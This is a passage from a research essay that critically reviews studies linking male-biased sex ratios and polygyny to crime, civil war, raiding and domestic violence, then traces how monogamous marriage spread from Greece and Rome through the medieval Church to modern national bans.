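Crime and the sex ratio both rose across China, so the first two estimates could reflect almost anything else that changed in those years. The last estimate is meant to account for provinces developing at different speeds in ways the other controls miss. That is reasonable, but the estimate has a standard error of about 1.8, so the data are consistent with anything from roughly no effect to an effect twice as large as the estimate.

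The result also depends on whether researchers count people where they were born or where they live. Women are more likely than men to leave poor areas, so a surplus of men among residents can be a sign of a weak economy, which might itself raise crime. Edlund and colleagues prefer to count men by province of birth, because most male migrants expect to go home to marry. When they instead count the people living in each province in 2000, the last estimate falls to −1.2 and is not statistically significant.

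Between 77 and 91 per cent of China's criminal cases were property crimes, mostly theft. The study is therefore better evidence that a shortage of brides makes men steal than that it makes them violent. Henrich and colleagues add that the sex ratio had no effect on white-collar crime, which makes sense if the men who commit it have little trouble finding wives.

In *China's Sex Ratio and Crime*, Cameron, Meng and Zhang (2019) surveyed and ran experiments with male prisoners and comparable men outside prison. They related each man's behaviour to the sex ratio in his home prefecture, where migrants usually look for a wife. Men from prefectures with a higher ratio of men to women took more risks and were more impatient, which explained part of the increase in crime. The larger part came from pressure to look financially attractive, which led men to commit crimes that brought in money. They published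 a corrigendum in 2021.

This evidence compares men with different chances of marrying, so it supports link 3, that men take fewer risks under monogamy, better than the experiments with smokers and drug users that Henrich and colleagues relied on. But again, the extra crime is mainly a way of getting money.

### How many men in China are single?

In the 2000 census, 24 per cent of men aged 15 to 45 in the average county had never married, compared with 16 per cent of women. Edlund and colleagues found that where the sex ratio was 10 per cent higher, the share of men who had never married was about 1.5 percentage points higher. If all the extra men had stayed single, the increase would have been several times as large. Some may have married women from other counties or outside this age range.

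The surplus of men grew as the children born after 2000 reached adulthood. *Adult sex ratios* (Schacht, Beissinger and colleagues, 2022) reports that nearly 60 per cent of adults in parts of rural China are men. *The association between uneven sex ratios and violence* (Diamond-Smith and Rudolph, 2018) cites an estimate that 32 million men in China and 40 million in India will remain single between 2020 and 2080.

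The political scientists Valerie Hudson and Andrea den Boer warned in the early 2000s that unmarried men could destabilise Asia. According to BYU News, they found that men made up about 97 per cent of unmarried people aged 28 to 49 in China, and that 74 per cent of unmarried men had not finished high school. These men are poor as well as single, so it is harder to tell whether poverty or being single might lead them to commit more crime.

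Researchers disagree about whether places with more men than women have more crime. In a 2022 review, Schacht and colleagues say that China's never-married men tend towards antisocial behaviour and violence, as well as depression and suicide. But *Patterns of Family Formation in Response to Sex Ratio Variation* (Schacht and Kramer, 2016) cites research in places with many surplus men that found unmarried men were shy, withdrawn and often depressed, but no more violent. That finding is compatible with the lottery model, in which some men eventually stop competing.

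### India and other parts of Asia

Drèze and Khera (2000) compared Indian districts and found more murders, which are harder to hide from the police than most crimes, where men outnumbered women. Henrich and colleagues report that, after controlling for many other factors, moving from the sex ratio of Uttar Pradesh (1.12 men per woman) to that of Kerala (0.97) would halve the murder rate. If men committed all the murders and were equally likely to kill in both states, the smaller share of men would reduce the rate by only about 7 per cent.

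Drèze and Khera also separated the part of the sex ratio that came from births from the part that came from migration, and both parts predicted murder. This weakens the explanation that violent men move to certain districts. But parents who strongly prefer sons may live in places where men are quicker to use violence, for instance to defend family honour, or they may want sons because the area is dangerous. A comparison of districts at one time can't rule out either possibility. Literacy predicted fewer murders, while poverty and urbanisation predicted neither more nor fewer.

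Diamond-Smith and Rudolph used a United Nations survey of 10,178 men in Bangladesh, Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Papua New Guinea and Sri Lanka. They compared the men's answers with the ratio of men to women in their age group and region. Where the ratio was 0.1 higher, the odds that a man reported having raped a woman were 1.8 times as high. The odds of reporting violence against a partner were 1.6 times as high, and the odds of reporting a fight with a weapon were 1.4 times as high.

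The controls they describe include education, poverty and attitudes to women, but not country, which could matter a great deal. In Papua New Guinea, where men slightly outnumbered women, 62 per cent of the men surveyed reported having raped a woman, compared with 12 per cent in Bangladesh, where women outnumbered men. The two countries differ in many ways besides their sex ratios. The survey also asked whether a man had ever been violent, so the violence may have happened many years before the census that supplied the ratio.

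Married men in the survey had lower odds of having been in a fight with a weapon, but more than twice the odds of having raped a woman (including a partner) or been violent to a partner. Whether single or married men appear more dangerous therefore depends on the type of violence measured.

In *Skewed sex ratios and violence against women in Pakistan*, Campbell, Pracha and Mace (2025) used newspaper reports to study honour killings. In areas with more men, killings by unrelated people were more common relative to killings by the victim's family. They see this as consistent with greater competition among men, but warn that economic deprivation could explain it.

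### Comparing whole countries

Henrich and colleagues also tested whether countries with more unmarried men have more crime. They used data from the early 1990s for 75 to 86 countries, depending on the crime, and controlled for income, inequality, population density, democracy and whether the country was in Africa or Asia. In their regressions, countries where the unmarried share of men over 15 was five percentage points higher had about 12 per cent more murder, 18 per cent more assault and theft, 28 per cent more fraud and 29 per cent more rape. The result for assault was only marginally significant.

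Five points is also roughly their lowest estimate of how much the share of unmarried men rises when a society goes from no polygyny to widespread polygyny. Taken at face value, the two sets of regressions would imply that polygyny raises the murder rate by 12 per cent or more. But neither set controls for age, and a young population tends to have both more unmarried men and more crime, whatever its marriage system. The estimate for murder, the crime with the most reliable records, was also the smallest of the five.

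Comparisons using the sex ratio give the opposite result. The 2014 review by Schacht and colleagues found 20 studies of sex ratios and violence or crime. In nine of them, places with more men had more violence, and in nine they had less. One had mixed results and one found no relationship. The overall tie hides a fairly clear pattern:

| What the studies compared | More violence with more men | Less violence with more men | Mixed or no relationship |
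| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Countries | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Deaths in war across traditional societies | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Places or periods within India or China | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Killings of women and partner violence in the United States | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Other violence in the United States | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Historical accounts | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The six comparisons of countries aren't six independent results, because five of them used United Nations figures. Henrich and colleagues had responded to one of the six, by Barber, which controlled only for infant mortality. They pointed out that men leave violent countries and die in their wars, so violence may cause the shortage of men. The same objection applies to the other five, and it means that any comparison of countries, including Henrich and colleagues' own, can show little about cause.

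### Why scarce women might make men behave better

Schacht and colleagues argued that, apart from the conflicting results, there was never a good theoretical reason to expect more violence where there are more men. They said that calls to abolish polygyny because of the danger from unmarried men rest on "equally flawed logic".

Schacht and Kramer's alternative, which they call mating-market theory, applies supply and demand to relationships. When women are scarce, a man who wants a partner has to offer what women want, including commitment if they want it. A father also has less reason to leave his family, because he is unlikely to find another partner. When men are scarce, they can have relationships with several women without marrying any of them. More men could therefore mean more stable families and less fighting over women.

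Schacht and Kramer tested the claim about families in 2,800 US counties. For every ten extra men per 100 women, the share of men who were married was 0.9 percentage points higher, and the share of women who were married was 3.1 points higher. Counties with more men also had fewer children born outside marriage. The result for men is the opposite of the one in Chinese counties, though both differences are small.

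In the United States, counties with a higher proportion of men have lower rates of homicide, aggravated assault, rape, other sex offences and prostitution, which also fits the theory. However, crime can itself reduce the number of men, since some go to prison or die young. The US census also counts prisoners as residents of the place where they are held, so a prison in a low-crime rural county adds men who can't commit crimes in its towns. The county figures therefore can't show that a shortage of men causes violence.

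The theory predicts more about men who have partners than about men who don't. In Schacht and Kramer's data, about 56 per cent of men were married on average, which leaves 44 unmarried men in a county with 100 men and 100 women. With 110 men and a marriage rate of 57 per cent, 47 would be unmarried. The number of unmarried men rises even though their share falls. According to the 2014 review, it is unclear how these men should be expected to behave. They might try to show that they would be good fathers, or they might fight, steal or rape.

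The theory also assumes that women can choose their partners. Schacht and Kramer used American data partly for this reason, and note that in parts of India men's control over women seems to have tightened as women became scarcer. *Sex ratios and gender norms* argues that a shortage of partners can make men more conciliatory or more coercive, and finds the clearest evidence of coercion in violence against partners. A man who would struggle to replace his wife may treat her better, or he may use force to stop her leaving. This could explain why American studies find more partner violence where men outnumber women, even though other violence is often lower.

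In many polygynous societies, a woman's family has a large say in whom she marries and receives bridewealth for her. A shortage of brides may therefore enrich her father without giving her the power to refuse a violent man. The calming effect that Schacht and Kramer expect in the United States should be weaker in these societies, and India is probably a better guide to them.

### Convicts in Australia

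Henrich and colleagues cite the American West, which had many single men and a lot of violence, and where crime fell as the number of women caught up with the number of men. But the men who moved there chose to, and may have been unusually reckless already.

Between 1787 and 1868, Britain transported 132,308 male convicts to Australia but only 24,960 women. Officials decided where the convicts lived, based on where the colonies needed labour. This allows a cleaner comparison, because violent men could not choose to settle in places with few women. In *Men. Male-biased sex ratios and masculinity norms*, Baranov, De Haas and Grosjean (2023) compared areas within the same state whose convicts had different sex ratios.

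Areas that historically had more men relative to women are still more violent today. An increase of one standard deviation in the historical ratio is associated with 8.8 per cent more assaults and 12.8 per cent more sexual assaults. Men in these areas are also more likely to kill themselves, and boys are more likely to be bullied at school. Rates of non-violent crime, suicide among women and bullying of girls are no different.

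Baranov and colleagues controlled for the number of convicts, since the areas might simply have received more criminals. Most convicts had been transported for a first offence, usually a minor theft. The results held when the researchers controlled for land, minerals and the early economy, which could have affected later violence through differences in labour needs between, say, farming and mining areas. They also held after controlling for the present sex ratio.

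Baranov and colleagues think that competition for women created norms of toughness, which fathers and schoolmates passed on. If so, a shortage of wives could make a society more violent long after the shortage has ended, and a ban on polygyny might take generations to have its full effect. But the study measures violence more than 150 years after most of the convicts arrived, so it can't show how the men who lacked wives behaved. The imbalance was also far larger than polygyny usually produces. Under the lottery model, competition would be about as strong with 5.3 men per woman as with 1.06.

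### Which comparisons can show a cause?

Researchers disagree partly because they measure crime differently. When the number of men rises by 10 per cent in a population that had equal numbers of men and women, crime per person rises by about 5 per cent, even if no man becomes more dangerous. To test the theory, researchers need to measure crime per man or find an effect too large for the extra men to explain, such as the one in India.

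Studies also need to count only the men and women who might marry each other. Nine of the 20 studies in the 2014 review used the sex ratio of the whole population, including children and elderly widows. A country where women live much longer than men can have more women overall and still have too few women of marrying age. Migrant workers cause a similar problem when they live in one place and look for wives in another. Schacht and Kramer point out that many men go to Alaska for short-term work, so its surplus of men may include many who aren't looking for a wife there.

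Averages for large areas also don't show who commits the crimes. A province can have more thefts and more bachelors without the bachelors being the thieves. The survey of six Asian countries and the study of Chinese prisoners avoid this problem by using individual men's answers, but the survey still can't separate the effect of the sex ratio from other differences between places.

The most informative studies use a surplus of men that arose for reasons unrelated to crime. Studies of the timing of China's one-child policy and the assignment of convicts in Australia come closest, and both suggest that a shortage of women increases crime. They deserve more weight than comparisons of countries and US counties, where crime may have changed the sex ratio. In 2022, Schacht and colleagues judged that the effect on violence "remains unresolved". That describes the literature fairly, but counting studies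 on each side gives weak designs as much weight as strong ones.

Even the two studies with stronger designs found increases in different kinds of crime, mostly theft in China and only violence in Australia. The Chinese men were responding to a current shortage of brides, and the Australians to norms that a past shortage may have left behind. Neither study gives a reliable estimate of how much violence a given number of extra bachelors would cause in a polygynous society.

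## Are polygynous societies more violent, in war and at home?

Researchers who study sex ratios use a surplus of men as a stand-in for polygyny. Others have compared polygynous and monogamous societies directly. Most of these researchers study organised violence, such as civil war, insurgency and cattle raiding, where young men who want a wife could be useful recruits.

### Polygyny and civil war

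In *Evolutionary psychological foundations of civil wars*, Kanazawa (2009) argued that the ultimate cause of conflict between groups may be how many women of reproductive age are available to their men. On this theory, when a few men monopolise the women, the others become frustrated and fight. In Kanazawa's data, polygyny was associated with more civil wars but not with more wars between states. That fitted the theory, which holds that men's psychology evolved before states existed and gives them no particular urge to join a bureaucratic army. Kanazawa considered the link between polygyny and civil war strong enough to call it the first law of civil wars.

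Gleditsch, Wucherpfennig and colleagues (2011), in *Polygyny or Misogyny?*, tried to check this but could not because Kanazawa refused to share the data. They still found several problems with the analysis, which covered 133 countries and wars from 1816 to 1980. It seems to have used conditions measured near the end of that period to explain wars throughout it. It also found that economic development made no difference to civil war, although development is among the most consistent predictors of civil war in other research.

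The polygyny scores are hard to reconstruct. Kanazawa took them from the *Encyclopedia of World Cultures*, which does not report how common polygyny is in any standard form. He counted the Kurds as polygynous, though their entry says that few men can afford even two wives, and the Turks as monogamous, though their entry does not mention polygyny. The same problem affects Henrich and colleagues' regressions on unmarried men, which used scores from the same source.

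Gleditsch and colleagues then ran their own test, reasoning that if men without wives start civil wars, the ethnic groups that practise polygyny should be the ones that rebel. They used a worldwide list of ethnic groups that records each group's access to political power and its involvement in conflicts with more than 25 battle deaths. The table shows their results converted into odds. Each row compares groups that have a characteristic with groups that lack it, holding the other characteristics constant.

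| Characteristic | Odds that a civil war begins | 95 per cent range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The group recently lost political power | 5.0 times as high | 2.5 to 10.3 |
| The group is excluded from political power | 3.3 times as high | 2.0 to 5.4 |
| The state allows polygamy | 1.8 times as high | 1.2 to 2.9 |
| The group practises polygyny | 1.2 times as high | 0.5 to 3.2 |

Gleditsch and colleagues conclude that polygynous groups are no more likely to fight. The last row is less decisive, because the data are consistent with polygynous groups having anywhere from half to three times the odds of fighting that other groups have. Their measure of polygyny was also rough. They counted a group as polygynous if the encyclopedia's index listed it under that heading, and the encyclopedia has less on dominant groups than on minorities. Such errors tend to hide a real relationship. The study refutes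 the idea of a law linking polygyny to conflict, but it doesn't rule out a moderate effect.

The result for states that allow polygamy is harder to dismiss. Gleditsch and colleagues suspect that legal polygamy is one sign of misogyny, and that misogyny, rather than polygamy itself, makes war more likely. People who accept violence and domination at home may also accept them in politics. When the researchers added an index of women's political, economic and social rights to a comparison of countries, better rights went with far fewer ethnic civil wars, and legal polygamy was no longer significantly associated with these wars.

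This supports their explanation less than it seems to. The index begins in 1981, so adding it cut the number of observations from 5,186 to 2,134. Over that shorter period, legal polygamy was not a significant predictor even without the index. Polygyny may also be one cause of women's low status. Henrich and colleagues argue that competition for wives gives men a reason to control their wives, daughters and sisters. If they are right, comparing only countries with similar women's rights removes part of the effect of polygyny. Or a society may permit polygyny because it already gives women few rights. We can't tell which is true by comparing countries.

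A follow-up, *Polygyny and conflict*, used more detailed information on each group's marriage practices and found that the involvement of polygynous groups in civil conflict depends on whether they are represented in government. So if frustration over marriage contributes to conflict, it seems to do so in combination with politics.

### African groups with polygynous neighbours

Raiding a neighbouring group takes much less organisation and political motive than fighting a civil war, so raids are a better place to look for the effects of unmarried men. *Polygynous Neighbors, Excess Men, and Intergroup Conflict in Rural Africa* (Koos and Neupert-Wentz, 2020) predicts that these men will attack other ethnic groups more than their own, because ethnic groups often work like extended families and punish members who misbehave.

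Groups in rural Africa that shared a higher percentage of their border with polygynous groups had more violent clashes with other groups. The data on marriage come from precolonial records, so recent fighting cannot have altered the customs they describe. These records still correlate with polygyny today. The analysis also controlled for ancient wars, the slave trade and malaria, any of which might have influenced both marriage customs and later conflict.

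The main weakness is that groups with different marriage customs also differ in other ways. Polygynous groups might keep more cattle, for example, or live further from the police. Some places also have very few monogamous groups to compare them with. Of 95 Nigerian groups in a standard collection of ethnographic records, only two were strictly monogamous.

Koos and Neupert-Wentz used the Afrobarometer, a survey of public opinion in African countries, to look for the mechanism linking polygyny to violence. Young men from polygynous groups were more likely than those from monogamous groups to feel that they were treated unequally, and were more willing to use violence. The theory predicts this, but the comparison is between groups rather than between single and married men. Men in a poor or marginalised group might give the same answers whether or not they had wives.

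Ash (2022), in *Does polygyny cause intergroup conflict?*, reanalysed the data in several ways. Some tests supported the original result and others led Ash to question it. In *Theory as guide to the analysis of polygyny and conflict* (2023), Koos and Neupert-Wentz replied that some of Ash's changes were reasonable but others had little basis in theory. They objected most to counting deaths instead of clashes, because deaths are counted less accurately and may have different causes from clashes.

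They have a point, because men who raid for wealth don't need to kill anyone, so a theory about raiding does not predict how many people die. But their reply also means that the study is evidence only about how often neighbours clash, and does not show that polygyny causes deadly wars.

### Boko Haram and the price of a wife

*The Brides of Boko Haram* (Rexer 2022) comes closest to isolating a cause. Boko Haram is an Islamist group, founded in north-eastern Nigeria in 2002, whose insurgency has killed more than 20,000 people. It has attracted young men with offers of marriage and has kidnapped large numbers of girls. Bridewealth is customary almost everywhere in Nigeria, and many villages are polygynous.

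Rexer needed something that changed men's chances of marrying but didn't affect the insurgency in any other way, and used rainfall from years earlier. Good rain while a girl is in her teens improves the harvest and makes her family richer, so her parents can wait for a better offer. In a polygynous village, that offer may come from a wealthy man who already has a wife. Bridewealth rises, and young men with little money marry later or not at all. In a monogamous village, wealthy married men can't take another wife, so the same rain should reduce young men's chances of marrying much less.

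Rexer used the Gini coefficient to measure how unequally wives were distributed. It is 0 when every man has the same number of wives and approaches 100 when one man has them all. In the imaginary society of 20 men, it is 56.5. If two of the top man's four wives had married two of the eight bachelors, it would be 44.5.

In the 2019 version of the paper, which used national household surveys from 2008 and 2013, Rexer estimated what happened when rainfall during the average woman's adolescence was one standard deviation above normal:

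| Outcome | Change in polygynous villages, compared with monogamous ones |
| --- | --- |
| Gini coefficient of wives | 9.9 to 12.8 points higher |
| Share of men who were married | 9.4 to 14.2 percentage points lower |
| Deaths linked to Boko Haram | 10 to 15 more per year |

Average wedding spending rose by 70 to 90 per cent in polygynous villages and did not change in monogamous ones. Boko Haram abducted more women in the polygynous villages. Overall, each extra point on the Gini coefficient meant roughly one more death a year (0.7 to 1.6).

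These effects are large. The change in the Gini coefficient is about as large as the change from moving two wives in the society of 20 men. The violence followed good harvests, which is striking because most research finds that rising incomes make rebellion less attractive.

The result depends on the assumption that past rainfall affected the insurgency only through marriage. Good harvests might also have left polygynous villages with more property to steal, for instance. Rexer controlled for current and recent rainfall and for wealth inequality, and also tested the effect of rain that fell before girls reached adolescence. That earlier rain had no significant effect on marriage and little or none on violence. If lasting prosperity had attracted the fighters, the earlier rain should have increased violence too.

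Rexer's study has other weaknesses. It counted a village as polygynous if the survey found even one man there with several wives, which was true of 61 per cent of villages. Such villages may respond differently to rain for reasons unrelated to marriage. The study also counts deaths where they occurred, but the attackers may have grown up elsewhere. Some of the violence could have come from fighters looking for women to abduct rather than from local bachelors joining armed groups.

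A Gini coefficient of wives also doesn't distinguish a man of 20 who will marry at 28 from one who will never marry, so the study is compatible with the view that polygyny mostly delays marriage. Gaddy and colleagues doubt that men would join Boko Haram merely because they had to wait to marry. Rexer's estimates suggest that some did, in a region where an insurgency was already recruiting, but they don't show that a shortage of brides would start an insurgency where there wasn't one.

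### Stealing cattle in order to marry

Cattle raiding should show the link between marriage and violence most clearly, because raiders can pay for a bride with the cattle they steal. Henrich and colleagues claim that Kuria men raid more when they have no sisters to bring in bridewealth. *Cattle raiding and household demography among the Kuria of Tanzania* (Fleisher, 1999), the source for this claim, studied 64 raiders and found that three quarters came from families with more sons than daughters.

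Raiders still seem to come from families with more sons than daughters more often than other young men do, but the difference is smaller than a comparison of three quarters with one half suggests. Every young man is himself a son, which tilts the count in his family towards sons. If boys and girls are equally likely, between 50 and 69 per cent of all young men in families of four to nine children come from families with more sons than daughters.

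The raiders may also have wanted the money for other things. Fleisher's later book, *Kuria Cattle Raiders*, describes modern raiders as well-organised gangs from several clans and ethnic groups who sell cattle for cash. Fleisher blames this on the colonial economy and the Tanzanian state's policies after independence. Marriage customs might influence which young men join the gangs, while the market for stolen cattle determines how much raiding there is.

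The Nyangatom, herders on the border between Ethiopia and South Sudan, show a different pattern. A Nyangatom man's family gives more than 30 cattle for a bride, and sometimes as many as 100. *Warfare and reproductive success in a tribal population* (Glowacki and Wrangham, 2014) reports how often 91 younger men went on small raids over three years. They averaged almost three raids each, though 12 went on none and five went on more than ten.

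Men with few older sisters or many older brothers did not raid more than others, as they should have if a lack of bridewealth drove men to raid. Among those who raided, the sons of men with several wives went most often, and they probably came from families with plenty of cattle. Frequent raiders did not have more wives than other men their age. A young man usually had to give the animals he captured to his older male relatives, who might repay him years later when he wanted to marry.

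The reward seems to have come late in life. Eleven of the 29 elders in the study were said to have been prolific raiders in their youth, and they had more wives and children than the other elders. The researchers judged these reputations by asking other old men, so some elders may have gained the reputation because they were successful. The comparison also leaves out raiders who died young, so it exaggerates the average reward for raiding.

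Nearly all Nyangatom men marry by their mid-thirties. Relatives help a man pay for his first wife but are less willing to help with a second, so he needs his own cattle to marry again. This pattern fits Henrich and colleagues' argument about the payoff slope better than their argument about men who cannot marry. A polygynous society with hardly any permanent bachelors may still have frequent violence if raiding helps husbands acquire more wives.

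*Between pride and shame* (Bijl and Quist, 2026) reports interviews with 23 cattle keepers in South Sudan, at least 15 of whom had taken part in raids. The main reasons they gave for raiding were revenge, poverty, prestige, social pressure and disputes over resources. They mentioned high bride prices less often. The sample is small, and men may prefer to say that they were avenging a relative. Poverty and bride prices are hard to separate where cattle serve as both savings and payment for a wife. But revenge can keep raids going whatever started them, so a change in marriage customs might not end them quickly.

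### Is polygyny or bridewealth the cause?

Bridewealth can give men a motive to raid even where nobody has two wives. A young man who needs ten cattle to marry and has six may raid to get the rest. Polygyny adds to this motive because married men who want another wife bid up the bridewealth and have a reason to raid themselves.

Hudson and Matfess (2017), in *In Plain Sight*, argued that rising bride prices help cause organised violence. Records of bride prices over time are scarce, so Cook and Thies (2021), in *In plain sight?*, instead used changes in population, economic growth and marriage rates, which should reflect how hard it is to marry. They found little support for a link with violence and attributed the earlier findings to poor data and missing controls. Because their measures are indirect, they could have missed a real effect of bride prices.

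Rexer's study is more useful here because almost every Nigerian group pays bridewealth, so it roughly compares bridewealth with polygyny to bridewealth without it. The same rain raised wedding costs and violence only where men practised polygyny, which suggests bridewealth is more likely to lead to violence when married men can also bid for brides. We can't tell from Nigeria what polygyny does where grooms pay nothing.

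The effect of a ban depends partly on whether bride prices would survive it. Henrich and colleagues cite an economic model by Michèle Tertilt in which bride prices disappear if a highly polygynous country enforces monogamy. If that is right, a ban would remove both causes at once. But if families kept asking for 30 cattle, a poor man would still have a reason to steal them, and limiting the payments might reduce violence more than limiting the number of wives.

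### War can also produce polygyny

Gleditsch and colleagues mention several studies that find more polygyny in societies where many people die in war. They point out that many second wives are widows, including widows of the husband's brothers, in which case polygyny is a response to a surplus of women and leaves no man without a wife. For example, if a war kills ten men in a society of 100 men and 100 women, ten of the survivors could marry a second wife and the other 80 could still have one each.

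Capturing women has a similar effect on the winners and the opposite effect on the losers. If the same society takes ten women from a neighbour that also had 100 men and 100 women, it has 110 women for its 100 men, and the neighbour has 90 women for its 100 men. The raiders become more polygynous, but the group they attacked has the new bachelors. A researcher who compared the two groups afterwards would find the polygynous one more warlike, even though none of its men had lacked a wife.

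Henrich and colleagues note that polygynous societies fight more wars, often to capture women, and treat this as support for their theory. But the correlation could arise because polygyny causes war, because war causes polygyny, or both. Men might raid for wives, and the captives would then make polygyny more common. Rexer avoids most of this problem by using earlier rainfall. Koos and Neupert-Wentz avoid some of it by using old marriage records, although a war in the 1700s could have shaped both a group's customs and its later feuds.

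Henrich and colleagues concede that polygyny might persist in societies that live by raiding because it is useful in war. They also speculate that despots find it harder to recruit soldiers and henchmen when few men are unmarried. On this view, polygyny can increase violence without weakening the society that practises it. Evidence that polygynous groups attack their neighbours would support the claim that monogamy calms men, but not the claim that it helps a society compete. The wider theory that polygyny destabilises societies and so gives way to monogamy also did poorly in a 2026 cross-cultural test by Šaffa and colleagues.

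### Violence at home

Henrich and colleagues also expect more violence inside polygynous households, because co-wives compete for the husband's resources and an older husband may use force to keep younger men away from his wives. They cite a review of 69 polygynous societies that found no relationship between co-wives that could be called harmonious, but co-wives can quarrel without violence. They also argue that unrelated adults in a household endanger children, though much of their evidence for this comes from stepfamilies in monogamous societies.

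The political scientists Rose McDermott and Jonathan Cowden (2015) compared countries. Henrich and colleagues cite similar regressions, in which countries with stronger norms of monogamy had less domestic violence, sex trafficking and female genital mutilation after controlling for national income.

These countries differ in region as well as income. Of the 28 highly polygynous countries that Henrich and colleagues list, all except Bangladesh and Kuwait are in Africa. Their figures on child mortality show how region can distort the comparison. In 1980 the rate was 19.4 per cent in the highly polygynous countries and 11.6 per cent in monogamous countries at similar latitudes. But it was 18.3 per cent in African countries with little polygyny, so most of the gap seems to have more to do with region and poverty than with marriage. The same could be true of domestic violence, which countries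 also define and record differently.

Comparing households in the same community removes many of these differences. David Lawson and colleagues (2015) did this in 56 villages in northern Tanzania. Villages with more polygyny had less food and children in worse health, but they were also in poorer and drier places. Within a village, children in polygynous households were generally no worse off than other children. Henrich and colleagues cite community studies in Tanzania and Chad that found poorer nutrition in polygynous households, so the harm may depend on the place, or on how much land and livestock polygynous men own. All of these studies measured food and health, so they don't show whether polygynous households are more violent.

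## How did monogamous marriage spread?

Most countries that require monogamy today took the rule, directly or indirectly, from ancient Greece and Rome. The Christian Church preserved it after the Roman Empire fell in the west. European colonists and missionaries, and governments that copied European law, then spread it to much of the rest of the world, though powerful men found ways around it at every stage.

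### Greece and Rome

The leading men in Homer's poems often have several women. But later Greeks saw polygyny as a custom of barbarians and tyrants, according to Scheidel.

Athens took an important step toward monogamy in the early sixth century BCE, when the lawmaker Solon reformed its family law. Scheidel quotes the classicist Susan Lape, who argues that Solon's laws excluded a man's children by concubines from his family. A rich man could still keep concubines and have children with them, but these children now added little to his power or prestige. Lape thinks the laws worked against the aristocracy, because only wealthy men could afford to raise children by several women.

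The Athenians temporarily allowed men to have two wives in the late fifth century BCE, after losing huge numbers of men in the Peloponnesian War. So many women were left without husbands that a man could take a second wife without leaving another man single. Monogamy was harder to impose on kings. Several rulers of Macedonia probably had more than one wife, even though the kingdom had adopted much of Greek culture.

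There is no sign that Rome ever had a tradition of polygyny. The Supreme Court of British Columbia's *Reference re* (2011), a judgment on Canada's polygamy ban, summarises historians' testimony on polygyny in Roman law. Only marriage could produce legitimate children, and for centuries lawmakers took monogamy so much for granted that the law barely mentioned men with two wives. In 258 CE the emperors ruled that nobody under Roman authority could have two wives, and told judges to punish offenders. The ruling cited an older edict that imposed *infamia*, a legal disgrace that barred a man from public office and limited his other rights. This penalty would have been much more serious for a senator than for a farm labourer.

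The same marriage rules formally applied to emperors, but ancient writers accused them of preying on women. Scheidel notes in *Walter Scheidel reviews Greco-Roman attitudes towards monogamy and polygamy* that these stories may be greatly exaggerated, but that the behaviour they describe would match that of rulers in other early empires, who openly had many women.

Ordinary Roman husbands could have sex with women they enslaved, and easy divorce let them marry several women in succession. Historians disagree about whether a married man could also have a concubine. In the sixth century, the emperor Justinian claimed that "ancient law" had forbidden it, but by then Christianity had influenced Roman law for centuries.

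### The Church against the nobility

The Bible does not ban polygyny outright, and Abraham, Jacob, David and Solomon all had several wives or concubines. In the early fifth century, the theologian Augustine called monogamy a "Roman custom". Scheidel suggests that the first Christians may have been monogamous simply because their religion developed in the Greek and Roman world.

After the Western Roman Empire fell, the Church became the main defender of monogamous marriage and worked to suppress polygyny among the Germanic and Slavic peoples. The Arab conquests spread Islam, which allows a man up to four wives, across the Middle East and North Africa. Around 1000, a synod led by Gershom ben Judah banned polygyny for the Ashkenazi Jews of Europe.

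At first the Church cared more about how many women a man had than about whether he had married them. *Polygyny and Monogamism in the Medieval West* (Rüdiger 2020) quotes a ruling by the Council of Toledo from about 400 CE. The council excommunicated any man who had both a wife and a concubine, but allowed an unmarried man with one concubine to take communion. Church authorities repeated this rule for eight hundred years.

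Many rulers ignored the rule of monogamy. Even Charlemagne's contemporaries disagreed about which of his women were wives and which were concubines. Rüdiger argues that the people involved often preferred to leave this unclear.

Powerful men also competed openly for women. Two rivals for the Norwegian throne raced over several hundred miles to carry off the same girl. In Muslim-ruled Córdoba in the eleventh century, agents of rival rulers bid against one another for a famous slave. In thirteenth-century southern France, rulers competed by composing love songs. Rüdiger thinks a ruler gained status by winning such contests, especially if he also humiliated a rival. These stories fit the claim that powerful men compete harder when they can gain more women, but they show that such competition need not be violent.

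The Church gained much more control over marriage in the twelfth century. It began to treat marriage as a sacrament, created by the consent of the man and the woman, and its courts decided who was married. Gratian's collection of Church law, which became the standard one, barred a Christian man from having even two women at once. Church courts could excommunicate offenders and hand them over to the secular authorities for punishment.

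This mattered to kings and nobles because the validity of a marriage could determine whose sons were legitimate. A king could still have a mistress, but if a court held that her son was illegitimate, rivals had grounds to challenge the son's inheritance. The Church also fought divorce, closing off another way for a rich man to have children with several women. Scheidel believes these campaigns made monogamy more effective, although men continued to have casual relationships with servants and other subordinates.

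The theologian Thomas Aquinas argued in the thirteenth century that polygyny turned wives into rivals and denied children their father's full attention. The Supreme Court of British Columbia did not mention the men polygyny leaves without wives when it summarized these arguments.

Protestants later moved control of marriage from the Church to the state but kept the rule of monogamy. One exception was the Anabaptists, a radical group who practised polygyny in the German city of Münster in 1534 and 1535.

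### One rule among many

Church law limited men to one wife, but it also required both spouses to consent, forbade marriage between close relatives and made divorce difficult. Each of these rules could have changed society on its own. For example, a ban on marrying relatives forces families to find spouses outside their kin, which might weaken clans and reduce feuds between them.

The effects of these rules are hard to separate because the same courts enforced them in the same places. If regions with a longer history under the Church were more peaceful today, the cause could be the limit on wives, the ban on marrying cousins, the restrictions on divorce or something else the Church brought, such as schools. To separate the effects, researchers would need regions that adopted one rule without the others. Greece and Rome had monogamy with easy divorce, but they also had slavery and differed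 from medieval Europe in many other ways.

The Church's support for celibacy complicates the comparison further, because the number of unmarried men in medieval Europe depended on much more than how many wives a nobleman had. Monasteries and the priesthood took men out of the marriage market, and convents took out women. Rüdiger calls the convents a game of brinkmanship in societies whose warriors already competed for women.

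### National bans

European settlers and missionaries took monogamy to the colonies, and several countries that Europeans had not colonised adopted it as they modernised. Scheidel notes that nobody has traced this process systematically. The usual dates conceal large differences in what governments did:

| Country | Year | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Japan | 1880 | Legislation against polygyny began |
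| Canada | 1890 | Parliament made polygamy a crime |
| Turkey | 1926 | A mostly Muslim country banned polygyny |
| Thailand | 1935 | National ban |
| China | 1950 or 1953 | National ban, with sources disagreeing on the date |
| India | 1955 | Ban for Hindus only |
| Tunisia | 1956 | Another mostly Muslim country banned polygyny |
| Nepal | 1963 | National ban |
| Ivory Coast | 1964 | National ban |

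China's Marriage Law of 1950 prohibited bigamy and concubinage. Scheidel dates the ban to 1953, as do Henrich and colleagues. They may mean that year's national campaign to enforce the law.

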